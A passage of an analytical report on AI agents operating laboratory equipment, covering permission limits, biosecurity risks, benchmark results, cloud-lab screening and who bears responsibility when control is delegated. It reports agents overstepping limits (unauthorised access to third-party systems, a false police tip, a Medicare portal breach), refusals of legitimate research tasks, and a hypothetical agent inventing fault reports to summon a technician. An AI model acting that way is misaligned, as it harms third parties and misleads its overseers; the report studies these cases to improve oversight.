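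These calculations show what the agent is allowed to do, but if the university wrote its limit of 12 only in the agent's instructions, the sampler would still accept 16 samples. The owner is therefore safer enforcing its limit on its own machine, where it does not have to rely on the university's software. The Toronto laboratory did this with a list of approved methods that the instrument's own computer checked. A researcher's approval of a campaign could not override that list.

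### Withdrawing permission during a run

An owner may change its mind after the agent has started work. Suppose the agent has used seven filters and is pumping water through the eighth when the water authority withdraws its permission. The agent may not start any new samples, even though the university's limit would have allowed four more. If the authority had instead cut its limit from 16 filters to ten, the agent could have used two more after the eighth.

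Withdrawing permission does not necessarily stop the pump. In the Toronto system, turning off agent execution takes effect before the agent's next action that would change anything, but an injection already running on the instrument finishes, even after an emergency stop. The same rule could make sense for the sampler, because stopping the pump halfway would use up the filter and give the university a smaller preserved sample than letting it finish.

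The authority would still need a separate command to stop the pump at once, in case the pumping was dangerous. The Oak Ridge system offers both kinds of stop, one that completes the current step first and one that acts immediately and loses at most the measurement in progress.

Withdrawing the agent's access may not stop a sequencing run already in progress. If the commercial laboratory closes the university's account ten hours into a 72-hour run, the sequencer could continue for another 62 hours, but the agent could no longer stop it because the stop command requires the account. The university would lose control of the run while its sample was still being used up. The laboratory should therefore decide what to do about the run before it closes the account.

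Jobs that have not started can cause a similar problem. If the sampler checks permission only when it receives a schedule, it could keep taking samples after the authority has withdrawn consent. Checking again before each sample would prevent this.

### The cost of approval points

A person who had to approve each action could catch some mistakes before they reached the machine, but the machine might have to wait. If the researcher had needed to approve each of the 13 wells that the Toronto agent submitted during its longest period alone, and had taken 20 minutes each time, the waits would have totaled 4 hours and 20 minutes. The researcher would also have had to stay available throughout.

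The Oak Ridge researchers got a full day's results from about two hours of human work. Planning took 20 to 30 minutes, the run took about 40 minutes of an operator's time, and the analysis took about an hour. The measurements alone would have taken a researcher most of a working day by hand.

But those 40 minutes do not seem to include all the attention people gave the run. Ievlev and colleagues report that nobody intervened at the instrument in the last 6.7 hours, but the index to their transcript lists two messages from a person during that time. In one of them, 6 hours and 40 minutes into the run, the person told the agent to finish on its own, so someone was evidently still following the work until then.

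A pause can also spoil an experiment. Ievlev and colleagues give the example of studying how atoms spread through a heated material, where the time between measurements is part of the experiment. Such a study should run without interruption, with a check on the whole series at the end.

The value of a person's approval depends on their expertise. R&D World reports that AutoLabs, a program that writes instructions for a laboratory robot, produced much better results when an expert systems engineer worked with it. Even the expert missed some errors, including an unintended delay that ruined the timing of an experiment. When people without that expertise answered the program's questions, the results were less accurate than when it worked alone. This case study covered one instrument in one laboratory, but it is a good reason not to assume that adding a person makes a system safer.

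The approver also needs the right information and a reason to refuse. The ecologist could judge whether another sample would help the study, but the water authority knows how many filters it needs for an emergency. It would make sense to let the agent take the first samples after a storm without asking and to require the authority's approval before it uses any of the reserve filters. If nobody answers, the agent should not use them.

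Stopping a failed sequencing run needs a different rule, because waiting for approval wastes more of the flow cell. The laboratory could let the agent stop its own run and tell a person afterwards. The agent could be wrong about the failure, so the laboratory would have to weigh the harm of ending a good run early against the harm of letting a bad one continue.

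## What large-scale harm could follow

A sequencer makes nothing, and a sampler collects only what is already in the water. Neither machine could start an epidemic by itself. But an AI agent that controls them could contribute to serious harm to thousands of people by three routes:

- A disease surveillance programme misses an outbreak, or reports one that is not happening, because the agent chose the wrong samples or misread the data.
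- The agent collects hazardous material or data without the review that a human project would get.
- The agent connects a sequencer to machines that make biological material, leaving nobody between them who might notice a problem.

### Outbreaks that surveillance misses

Health agencies sequence samples from patients, farms and sewage to find out which diseases are spreading. In *BioSecBench-Surveillance*, Bhasin, Flyangolts and colleagues (2026) cite one case in which sewage revealed the spread of a virus that sequencing of patients' samples had missed, and another that led to an investigation and a vaccination campaign. They argue that the bottleneck is shifting from producing data to interpreting it, which still depends on experts.

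An AI agent that analysed the data as it arrived could save days, and early in an outbreak days matter a great deal. If cases double at a steady rate, then:

cases after a delay = cases now × 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

With a doubling time of four days, a 12-day delay means eight times as many cases.

Governments and researchers want to use AI to detect biological threats early. A report from Harvard's Belfer Center proposes a system that would combine sewage, air, genetic and clinical data to spot outbreaks early. *Great Britain*, a British government announcement reprinted in the St Kitts Nevis Observer, describes a new AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. One of the lab's first aims is to detect biological threats earlier.

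An agent can also add to the delay. Suppose a city lets an agent choose which sewers to sample and rates it by how often it finds disease. The agent might keep returning to districts where it has found disease before, while an outbreak grows in a district it rarely samples. This mistake would be less likely if the agent favoured places where its predictions were least certain, as the models in PNNL's river study did. The agent could also give a nanopore sequencer a target list that leaves out the new disease.

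#### How well AI agents read surveillance data

Bhasin and colleagues tested how well AI agents analyze sequencing data, but not how well they choose samples. Their benchmark has 100 tasks, each based on a decision in real surveillance work. The agent receives sequencing data and a question, such as which organisms a sample contains, but no instructions on which method to use. A program then compares its answer with one the researchers established beforehand. The researchers tested 16 combinations of an AI model and the software around it, running each combination three times per task.

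The combinations correctly answered between 14 and 50 percent of the tasks they attempted, averaging 41 percent. Scores also varied by type of task.

| Type of task | Tasks | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing a sample to its likely source | 12 | 50% |
| Identifying the organisms in a sample | 16 | 46% |
| Finding signs of drug resistance | 15 | 42% |
| Identifying variants of an organism | 23 | 41% |
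| Finding markers of toxins or of the ability to cause disease | 12 | 39% |
| Recognising genetic engineering | 12 | 35% |
| Noticing something unexpected | 10 | 20% |

The lowest score matters most for a new outbreak, because nobody can tell the agent what to look for. The agents often dismissed a dangerous organism as normal background when it was present in small amounts. They nearly always picked suitable analysis programs, but then used the wrong reference genome or threshold, or misinterpreted a correct result.

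Claude Opus 4.8 scored 52 percent on the unexpected-signal tasks with one set of software around it and 14 percent with another. There were only ten such tasks, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a health agency could not rely on a score the same model got in another organization's system.

Refusals are a further problem, because a sample that a model refuses to analyze goes unread unless a person takes over. In their best combinations, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were both correct 50 percent of the time when they did not refuse. But Opus 4.8 refused 19 percent of its attempts and GPT-5.5 refused 8 percent, so their shares of correct answers across all attempts, including refusals, were 40 and 47 percent.

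Newer models may do better. Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on *BioSecBench-Function*, a companion benchmark on what a pathogen or variant does, with 50.3 percent of attempted tasks correct. The two benchmarks use different tasks, so their scores do not show whether models have improved at surveillance.

#### From a wrong answer to a missed outbreak

None of these scores is the chance of detecting a real outbreak, which may appear in many samples. If an agent catches the signal in any one sample with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, then:

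chance of missing it in all n samples = (1 − p)^n

If p were 0.2 and the agent's mistakes were independent, it would miss the signal in all ten samples only about 11 percent of the time. But its mistakes may not be independent. An agent that sets its threshold too high will make the same mistake with every sample, so the chance of missing the outbreak could stay close to 80 percent. Bhasin and colleagues found that different models tended to fail on the same types of task, so a second AI model might not be much of a check on the first.

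Outbreaks can also be found without surveillance, since sick people still go to clinics. The harm is therefore a delayed response, and the length of the delay depends on what the agent replaced. Even a poor agent may catch something if nobody had time to read the data before, but a health agency that dismisses its analysts and treats a lack of alerts from the agent as an all-clear could be worse off than before.

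A false alarm could lead a city to close a water supply, or could frighten people away from hospitals. After several false alarms, officials might ignore a real warning. The agents in the benchmark raised false alarms less often than they missed real signals. A false alarm is also easier to correct than a missed signal, because an alarming result gives people a reason to test again.

### Collecting hazardous material or data without review

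Scientists who plan to work with dangerous organisms usually have to explain the project to someone first. GAO's *Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2026), a report to the US Congress, describes federal guidelines meant to reduce the risks of accidents and misuse in biomedical laboratories. The United States added a policy on high-risk biological research in July 2026. According to Wain-Hobson's *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, the policy applies to lead scientists, their institutions and federal agencies, and places clear responsibility on the lead scientist. That arrangement works only if the lead scientist knows what work is being done on the project.

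An agent can change a project after the review. In the crayfish example, suppose the university approves the survey, and the agent then finds signs of a disease in the reads. It orders more samples near a farm to find the source. Each command is within its permissions, but together they amount to a disease investigation that no committee has considered. The technician who collects the filters may have no protective equipment. The ecologist may learn about the investigation from a weekly summary, after the agent has saved the data in a folder that dozens of people can open.

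Data of this kind can be hazardous even if the filters are not, because people can copy it and nobody can recall every copy. Researchers already treat some of it as sensitive. For example, Bhasin and colleagues restrict access to their full set of tasks, in line with biosecurity practice.

This route to catastrophe has more steps than the first. The organism was in the river before the agent sampled it, and finding it may well help the people downstream. Large-scale harm would also require someone to mishandle the material badly or use the data to do harm. AI control should also be compared with human review as it actually works. Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* notes that unlicensed laboratories in the United States have operated until someone discovered them by accident.

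The AI model might refuse to take part, but its refusals are a poor substitute for review. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* describes a test with 61 legitimate research tasks and 46 fictional ones that concealed a hazard. Across 16 combinations of model and software, refusal rates ranged from 7 to 74 percent on the legitimate tasks and from 1 to 62 percent on the hazardous ones. Many combinations refused the legitimate tasks at least as often as the hazardous ones.

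*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of possible safeguards, recommends that automated laboratories require human authorisation at safety-critical stages and keep logs that nobody can alter. A change in a sampling agent's purpose should count as such a stage. The university could let the agent take more crayfish samples without asking, but require it to get a person's approval before looking for anything else.

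### Connecting machines that read DNA to machines that make it

A sequencer can help an agent make biological material by showing whether the DNA a machine has assembled matches the design. The agent can then use the result to plan its next attempt. AutoDNA already makes and sequences DNA in one system. OpenAI and Ginkgo used a similar cycle of designing, making and measuring in their protein experiments. They tested more than 36,000 mixtures in six rounds, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*.

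In an ordinary project, several people see the work before it is finished. A supervisor reads the plan, a supplier receives the order for DNA, a technician prepares the samples, and staff at another laboratory may sequence them. Any of them could raise a concern, even if none of them is looking for danger. If an agent designs the experiment and sends commands to machines in one building, the only other person involved may be someone who refills the chemicals.

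AI agents are already good at one part of this work, writing instructions for laboratory robots. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues found that every agent they tested outscored the median human expert at this task, and that AI-written instructions worked in all three of their real laboratory trials.

*Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026), a research roadmap, places the greatest risk of misuse in combining capable agents with remotely operated laboratories, because automation lowers the barrier for everyone, not just legitimate researchers. In NPR's *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots*, Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford who is enthusiastic about AI in research, similarly worries that people with little or no training could run experiments with questionable goals. The founders of Ginkgo told NPR that people still have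 to supply the right questions and constraints.

Connecting the machines leaves jobs unchecked only if nobody replaces the human checks. A machine that makes DNA could refuse any job that separate screening software has not authorised, whoever sent the command. But such software checks a sequence against known dangers, while a technician who has seen the whole project might notice that its stated purpose makes no sense.

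### What still stands in the way

Sceptics think people exaggerate the danger from remotely operated laboratories, or "cloud labs". *no there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts only a handful that an outside scientist could use. A 2025 count by RAND, an American research organisation, found 15, but the essay's author believes most of those serve only their owners. At one of the main providers, contracts reportedly start above $250,000 a year. The provider's staff help new customers adapt their experiments to the machines, and ask what the experiments are for.

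Brockmann, Héau and Maletta (2025) write in *Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem* that customers still need laboratory experience to define an experiment and understand why it might fail. They consider it highly unlikely that anyone could use a remote laboratory to produce weapons on a military scale without being detected. Any misuse would probably be limited to development and testing, which are only part of what a weapon requires.

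Automation affects these obstacles differently.

| Obstacle | What it limits | Effect of automation |
|---|---|---|
| People restock and repair the machines | Long projects without support on site | Still there, but the worker may see only a request for a refill |
| Supplies run out | The amount of work | Still there, though an efficient agent gets more from the same stock |
| The work takes skill | Who can do it | Weaker, as agents write the instructions and interpret the results |
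| Staff discuss the customer's aims | Projects with no good explanation | Much weaker if an agent sets up the work through a programmable interface |
| An outside laboratory can refuse | Suspicious orders | Weaker if software accepts orders without a person reading them |
| The laboratory keeps records | Nothing at the time, but they help investigators | Stronger, because automated laboratories record every action |

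The physical obstacles have therefore weakened less than the human ones. Someone still has to be in the building to refill bottles, but that person learns little about the experiment. Finite supplies limit how much a laboratory can make or sequence, but they are less of an obstacle to a project that seeks information.

The sceptics' case also depends on how remote laboratories work now. According to the essay, each provider has its own specialised software, which customers have to learn. Shared formats such as the Model Hardware Standard could reduce how much they have to learn, and AI agents could learn the software for them. The essay's author ranks remote laboratories low among current biological risks but still thinks it reasonable to start building safeguards now. For specialised projects, the author worries more about contract research organisations, where people do the work by hand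 for a client. Human staff are evidently not a sufficient safeguard if they do not ask what the work is for.

### Screening the customers of remote laboratories

Most proposals for remote laboratories borrow from the DNA synthesis industry, where suppliers check orders for dangerous sequences and may also check who is buying. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* reports proposals for a security consortium of remote laboratories and for "know-your-customer" checks, which are identity checks like those banks make on new clients. The essay on the Effective Altruism Forum recommends screening the instructions for an experiment as well as the DNA it uses. It also recommends common standards and laws so that a customer refused by one provider cannot simply go to another.

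Some providers of remote laboratories have begun to screen experiments voluntarily, according to Brockmann and colleagues. Customers generally have to give personal information, an affiliation and payment details before they can use a laboratory. But it is unclear how far a provider could verify an affiliation, and an experiment that uses nothing from an official list of dangerous materials gives few warning signs. These checks would probably hinder an independent group more than they would a government, which could hide behind a real university.

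Export controls can require a licence to send listed materials or technical data abroad, but many experiments involve only basic research, which is usually exempt. Countries also disagree about whether letting a foreign customer use software online counts as an export.

NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a stricter White House policy on buying DNA, issued on 5 November 2026 and taking full effect in October 2027. Recipients of federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, screen every order of 50 or more bases, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The machines must block any job that approved screening software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

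This policy is relevant to the third route because it puts a check between an agent and a machine that makes DNA, but it does not cover privately funded buyers. NTI describes the policy's customer checks as applying to sales of DNA and equipment, so a remote laboratory could buy all its DNA from a certified supplier without checking who sends commands to its robots.

A broader bill introduced in the U.S. Senate in January, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, would require every company that sells synthetic DNA or DNA-making equipment to people in the United States to check its customers, regardless of how those customers are funded. A company that broke the rules could owe up to $750,000. The bill's definition of a "covered provider" does not mention remote laboratories, so a laboratory that ran experiments but sold neither DNA nor the equipment would seem to fall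 outside it.

Another bill would expand access through a national network of remote laboratories, according to *Cloud LAB Act* (2026), a summary by NSCEB, a commission that advises Congress on biotechnology. Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. In October, the US Treasury proposed a rule that does name remote laboratories, but it concerns American investment in foreign companies, according to National Law Review's *Treasury Proposes to Include Biotechnology as Prohibited Technology under COINS Act*.

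Other governments are also working on screening DNA orders. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, compares efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt American rules to keep access to the American market. Work on remote laboratories is at an earlier stage. Joshua, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, announced in November that Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, was just starting a programme to cover automated laboratories and contract research organisations.

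Even a thorough identity check might miss an AI agent. In the crayfish example, the commercial laboratory could verify the university when the account is opened, and the university could hand the account to an agent a year later. The customer would still be legitimate, but the laboratory would know nothing about the software choosing the experiments. Besides checking identity, the laboratory would need to ask whether an agent sends the commands, who supervises it, and what kinds of work the university has approved. If the agent requested any other kind of work, a person at the laboratory could call the university before the machine started.

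## Why responsibility is hard to assign when control is delegated

When an organisation hands control of a machine to an AI agent, the people who can see a problem are often not the people who can stop it, and the person blamed may have been unable to do either. For example, whoever answers a call from a laboratory might know little about what the agent was doing.

### A mistaken run on the river

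Suppose that in the crayfish example, heavy rain starts on the day the technician fits 24 new filters. Nobody has given the agent a filter budget. It gets river levels from a flood agency's gauge and takes a sample every six hours while the water is high. The river falls after two days, but silt has jammed the gauge, which keeps reporting high water. The agent goes on using four filters a day and runs out at the end of the sixth day. Only the first eight samples were useful.

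On the tenth day, a tanker overturns upstream. The technician isn't due for another 18 days, and by the time the water authority can send someone with new filters, the worst of the spill has passed the sampler.

| Party | Its part in the mistake | What it knew | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | Trained the model that chose the sampling times | Nothing about the reserve or the gauge | Trained the model to check odd readings |
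| University | Gave the agent an account and no budget | That the sampler held 24 filters | Taken the agent off the job |
| Ecologist | Asked for frequent samples after rain | Nothing until a weekly summary on day seven | Told the agent to stop |
| Water authority's office | Left the emergency reserve unprotected | The time of every sample, but not the reason | Closed the university's account |
| Technician | Fitted the filters | That the gauge was full of silt, after driving past on day four | Only reported it, having no account on the sampler |
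| Flood agency | Let the gauge silt up | Nothing about the sampler | Cleaned the gauge |
| Sampler's manufacturer | Built no way to reserve filters | Nothing about this river | Added one |

The office could have stopped the sampling but had no reason to think anything was wrong. The technician had seen the cause of the problem but could not change the schedule, and did not know that the agent relied on that gauge. If they had spoken on day four, they might have saved eight filters.

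### Many hands

The political scientist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He argued that in government, so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result.

Thompson preferred to judge people individually, by whether their acts or omissions helped cause the result and whether they had an excuse, such as ignorance that was not their fault. Thompson rejected blaming whoever is at the top, who may have had little to do with the decision, and also rejected blaming everyone in the organisation, which treats an official who objected the same as one who caused the harm.

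In the river case, almost every party contributed to the loss of filters, since a budget, a clean gauge, a protected reserve or an earlier summary would each have saved some. Comparing what each party knew is a better way to tell them apart. The flood agency could not have known that its gauge was driving somebody else's pump. The university knew that the machine held 24 filters and could have worked out that using four a day would empty it in six days. The water authority knew that it wanted a reserve but never told the university or set one in the software. The university and the water authority should carry most of the responsibility, though people could reasonably disagree about how to divide it.

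Tests of AI agents can also involve several organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems. A partner organisation built all four tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. The systems it entered belonged to third parties, who had even less chance than the water authority to ask for safeguards beforehand.

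The water authority has an agreement with the university but not with the AI company. If the authority suspected that the model was at fault, it would have to ask the university to get an explanation from the company, and the university might not want to draw attention to its own missing budget.

### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system fails, people often start by blaming whoever was closest to the machine. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for such a failure despite having had limited control over the system. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In this case, the person absorbs the blame and the technology is protected.

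One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The plant's automatic system received data on the water level in the steam generator, but the control room had no direct display of it, so the operators had to infer the level from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps.

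Within two weeks, a front-page headline blamed the accident mainly on human error. A presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant but also wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". Elish accepts that the operators made things worse. But managers had let a clogged pipe cause trouble for weeks, workers had followed orders to test valves in a way that cut corners, and somebody had designed a control room that hid the water level.

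In the river case, the technician is the obvious person to blame, since nobody in the town has ever seen anyone else at the sampler. A local newspaper could truthfully report that the technician left the machine unattended for ten days, although the schedule called for this. The ecologist could also be blamed. Suppose the university had required the ecologist to approve each sample by clicking a button on a screen that showed the river level but not the number of filters left. The log would then contain 24 approvals by a named person. An investigator who read it might conclude that a human had been in charge all along, even though the ecologist had approved the samples without seeing the one number that mattered.

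Adding a person to an automated system can make responsibility look clearer than it is. Elish opens with a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the system and take over in an emergency, faced possible criminal charges. Whether such blame is fair depends on what the person could see and do in the time available, which is hard to judge from a job title.

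### The responsibility gap

When many people contribute to an outcome, the difficulty is dividing responsibility among them. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that sometimes nobody may be responsible. We normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because they can predict and control what it does. But a machine that learns can come to behave in ways that neither could have predicted. Matthias thought it would be unjust to blame them for that behaviour, and nobody can sensibly blame the machine. A society that uses such machines would then have to accept some harms for which nobody is responsible. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, similarly defines responsibility gaps as situations in which no moral agent is responsible.

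One reply is that people are responsible for choosing to use something unpredictable. The owner of an untrained dog is responsible for a bite even if nobody could have known whom the dog would bite, because the owner could foresee that general kind of harm. By that standard, there is no responsibility gap in the river case, because an empty sampler was a foreseeable result of unlimited sampling.

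The reply is weaker if nobody had reason to consider that kind of harm. Suppose the agent learned that reporting a fault brings a technician to refill the sampler, and began reporting faults that did not exist. One day the technician drives out to a false alarm while a real pollution alarm goes unanswered elsewhere. Weeks of testing might have given the university no hint of this. The university would still be responsible for deploying the agent, and perhaps for repairing the damage. But it seems wrong to blame its staff as severely as if they had ignored a warning. People would want to assign more blame than that, but there may be no one who deserves it.

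### Tracking and tracing

A different answer to Matthias comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where critics feared that nobody would be responsible for unlawful killings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, argue that people can remain responsible for a system without directing its every move. They also apply the idea outside the military, for instance to self-driving cars. A system is under "meaningful human control", in their sense, if it meets two conditions:

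- **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings.
- **Tracing.** It is possible to trace the outcome back to at least one person, somewhere in the chain of design and operation, who was in a position to understand what the system could do and to accept responsibility for it.

This differs from the power to start, set, change or stop a machine. A system could fail both conditions even if a person held a stop button, because it might not respond to anything that mattered to people and nobody might ever have understood it. A well-designed system might meet both conditions while nobody was supervising it.

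#### Did the agent track the right reasons?

The crayfish agent failed the tracking condition partly because it acted as if the river were still high. The gauge was its only source of information about the water level. The Claude models in the cybersecurity tests had a similar problem, since their instructions wrongly described the real internet as a simulation. An agent could catch some of these errors by comparing sources. Four dry days in the rainfall data should have cast doubt on the gauge's unchanged reading.

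The agent also failed to respond to the water authority's reason for saving filters, which nobody had put into its instructions. This is less clearly a failure under the condition as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven word it, because they refer to the reasons of the people who design and deploy the system, and the authority did neither. If the university had cared only about crayfish, an agent could have followed the university's reasons and still emptied the machine.

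The university seems to have had a moral reason to respect the authority's needs, whether or not its staff considered them. But this gives the authority little protection, since it had no say in what the university told the agent. When the equipment belongs to someone else, the owner needs its own way to influence how it is used, such as a reserve that the sampler itself enforces.

#### Can anyone trace the result to a person?

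The university's IT administrator created the agent's account and understood its permissions but had never heard of the filters. The ecologist knew about the filters but assumed that the agent took one sample a day. A manager at the water authority knew about the emergency reserve but thought that the ecologist was ordering the samples by hand. Together, the three knew enough to prevent the mistake, but none of them could have predicted it alone. The tracing condition fails on a strict reading, even though the agent did nothing surprising.

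Responsibility depends largely on what it means to be "in a position to understand" a risk. If the IT administrator was an obvious person to ask and could easily have told the ecologist how often the agent would sample after a storm, the ecologist was in that position and bears some responsibility for not asking. But it would be unfair to expect the ecologist to find an answer buried in the settings of a program that only its supplier could read.

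The tracing condition could also create a moral crumple zone if organisations applied it carelessly. A university could satisfy its lawyers by writing one name on a form, without giving that person the time to watch the agent or the means to stop it. Requiring that person to understand the system helps, but as the technician found, understanding is no use without the power to act. Before the university gave the agent access, it could have chosen one person, shown them that the agent might empty the sampler in six days, and given them a stop command and an alert at 12 filters, which would probably have taken an afternoon.

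### Two incidents on outside systems in 2026

AI agents affected two public bodies' websites in the summer of 2026, and neither body knew for almost 12 weeks. Both cases show how long it can take to connect an action with the people behind it, although neither involved laboratory equipment.

#### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that Anthropic had the model make up example tasks and perform them on randomly selected web pages. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms.

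The tip described a sighting of someone who matched "the description", but Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the page described no suspect. Claude had left the name and contact fields blank, as an anonymous witness might. Anthropic reads the transcript as Claude producing example content, not trying to deceive anyone. The police objected that an AI system had presented invented information as if it came from a person who knew about a killing.

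The tip went to spam, and no investigator received it. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that the police were unaware of the tip until Anthropic told them, and then found it in their records. Anthropic discovered the incident on 28 September and notified the police on 7 October. Anthropic and the police met the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026). By then Anthropic had ended the testing process that led to the tip and added a check to future tests.

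The police had the tip on record the whole time but could not tell from the message that an AI had written it. Only Anthropic could have ended the test, and it had the transcript but had not found the relevant part. The spam filter prevented most of the harm, but the police did not explain why it had caught the message, so an owner should not rely on a filter to stop the next one.

This action is not hard to trace to people. Somebody at Anthropic decided to send a model to random websites to perform tasks, and somebody wrote a list of forbidden actions that left out forms. They could have foreseen that the model might fill in a form that real people would read, even without foreseeing a murder inquiry. The case is therefore weak evidence for the kind of responsibility gap Matthias described, and better evidence that a list of prohibitions will leave something out.

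#### The Medicare portal in Australia

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the other case from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. Early on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. It broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

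OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing a great many past runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public. Staff noticed the message the next afternoon, in a daily check of the mailbox. The Prime Minister's office did not hear of the breach until nine days after the email arrived.

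OpenAI said it spent the time between finding the breach and reporting it "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the delay and the use of a public mailbox. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he also wanted investigators to find out why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

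| | Philadelphia police website | Medicare statistics portal |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acted | 18 July | 19 June |
| The developer found out | 28 September, 72 days later | By 12 August, up to 54 days later |
| The developer told the owner | 7 October, 9 days after that | 10 September, at least 29 days after that |
| Total delay | 81 days | 83 days |

The total delays were almost equal, but Anthropic spent most of its 81 days unaware of the tip, while OpenAI knew about the breach for at least four weeks before it sent the email. During those weeks, OpenAI could not repair the weakness in the portal, and Services Australia, which could have, did not know about it. A faster search of the records would have shortened the delay in Philadelphia, while a duty to report promptly would have helped more in Australia.

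Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that on 9 October, Trump administration officials said they were now requiring AI companies to notify affected parties of security incidents involving their models. The requirement helps only after a company has found the incident, so it would have saved at most nine days in Philadelphia.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts its cases into four categories, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website. The report describes the real-world impact of the cases found so far as minimal, which is fair for a tip that nobody read. Neither incident moved or heated any equipment or used up any supplies, and neither owner lost anything as hard to replace as a river sample.

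In both cases, one company had built the model, deployed it and given it its task. That should make responsibility about as easy to assign as it can be with an AI agent. In the river example, an AI company built the model, a university deployed it and an ecologist gave it its task. A commercial agent may also run on another supplier's software. Each party would have to recognise the problem and report it before the sampler's owner found out.

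### What records an equipment owner would need

After the mistaken run, the water authority's log would prove that somebody using the university's account had emptied the machine, but not whether that was a person or an agent. A more useful record would look something like this:

| Record | Example | What it would settle |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of the agent | Crayfish agent, its model and version, operated by the university | Whether a person or an AI sent the command, and whose AI it was |
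| Authorisation | The person who approved the agent's access, the date, and any limits | Who accepted responsibility, and for what |
| Command | Collect sample: filter 9, 1,000 ml | What the agent requested |
| Times | When the request arrived, and when pumping began and ended | The order of events |
| Result | 940 ml; stopped at the pressure limit | What the machine did |

If the model's version were recorded, the authority could check whether the sampling pattern changed on the day of an update. If it did, the authority would have reason to question the AI company. The authorisation should name a person as well as an organisation, because otherwise the authority would still have to work out who within the university was responsible.

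OpenAI proposed this kind of identification well before its agent entered the Medicare portal. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023), Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at the company suggested giving each running agent a unique identifier linked to information about the person it acts for, and compared this to business registration. Other parties could ask for the identifier before a high-stakes transaction, and some form of certificate could make it harder to fake. The paper's reasoning applies well to equipment, because people have more reason to supervise an agent if they know that others can trace its actions to them.

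A label the agent supplies about itself is weak evidence, because software can omit or copy it. The water authority would do better to issue the agent its own account, separate from the ecologist's, and refuse commands from any agent without one. The university could still let an agent use the ecologist's password, but doing so would then be a clear breach of the agreement.

Identification also has drawbacks, and it can't cover every case. A police force that required every informant to prove their identity would lose frightened witnesses, so a site for anonymous tips may have to accept that some tips will come from machines. An agent that breaks into a system may not present any identifier. Equipment owners can require identification more easily than the police can, because they don't need to offer anonymous access to a pump.

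### Why one party's logs are not enough

Each party records only its own part of the chain. The university's file shows what the agent requested and what came back, and the sampler's log shows when the valves opened. Neither would explain the 16 wasted filters, because the cause was a jammed gauge whose readings belong to the flood agency. An investigator would need all three records to see that the agent had followed its instructions, that the sampler had worked properly, and that the river had been low for four days.

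A party can also hold the relevant record without knowing it. Anthropic first looked for the cybersecurity incidents in about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, and found three cases. The search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Anthropic found these only in August, while gathering material for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and they contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

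An incomplete record can mislead even when everyone is honest. In the Toronto experiment, the researcher changed the injection limit without going through the approval procedure, so the original approval showed the wrong limit. Time zones can also cause confusion. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) puts the Medicare breach on 18 June, while Information Age, which uses Australian time, puts it on 19 June. A discrepancy like this could matter a great deal if the university had withdrawn the agent's permission at midnight and investigators needed to know whether the last sample came before or after. Logs from different organisations should therefore use one time standard.

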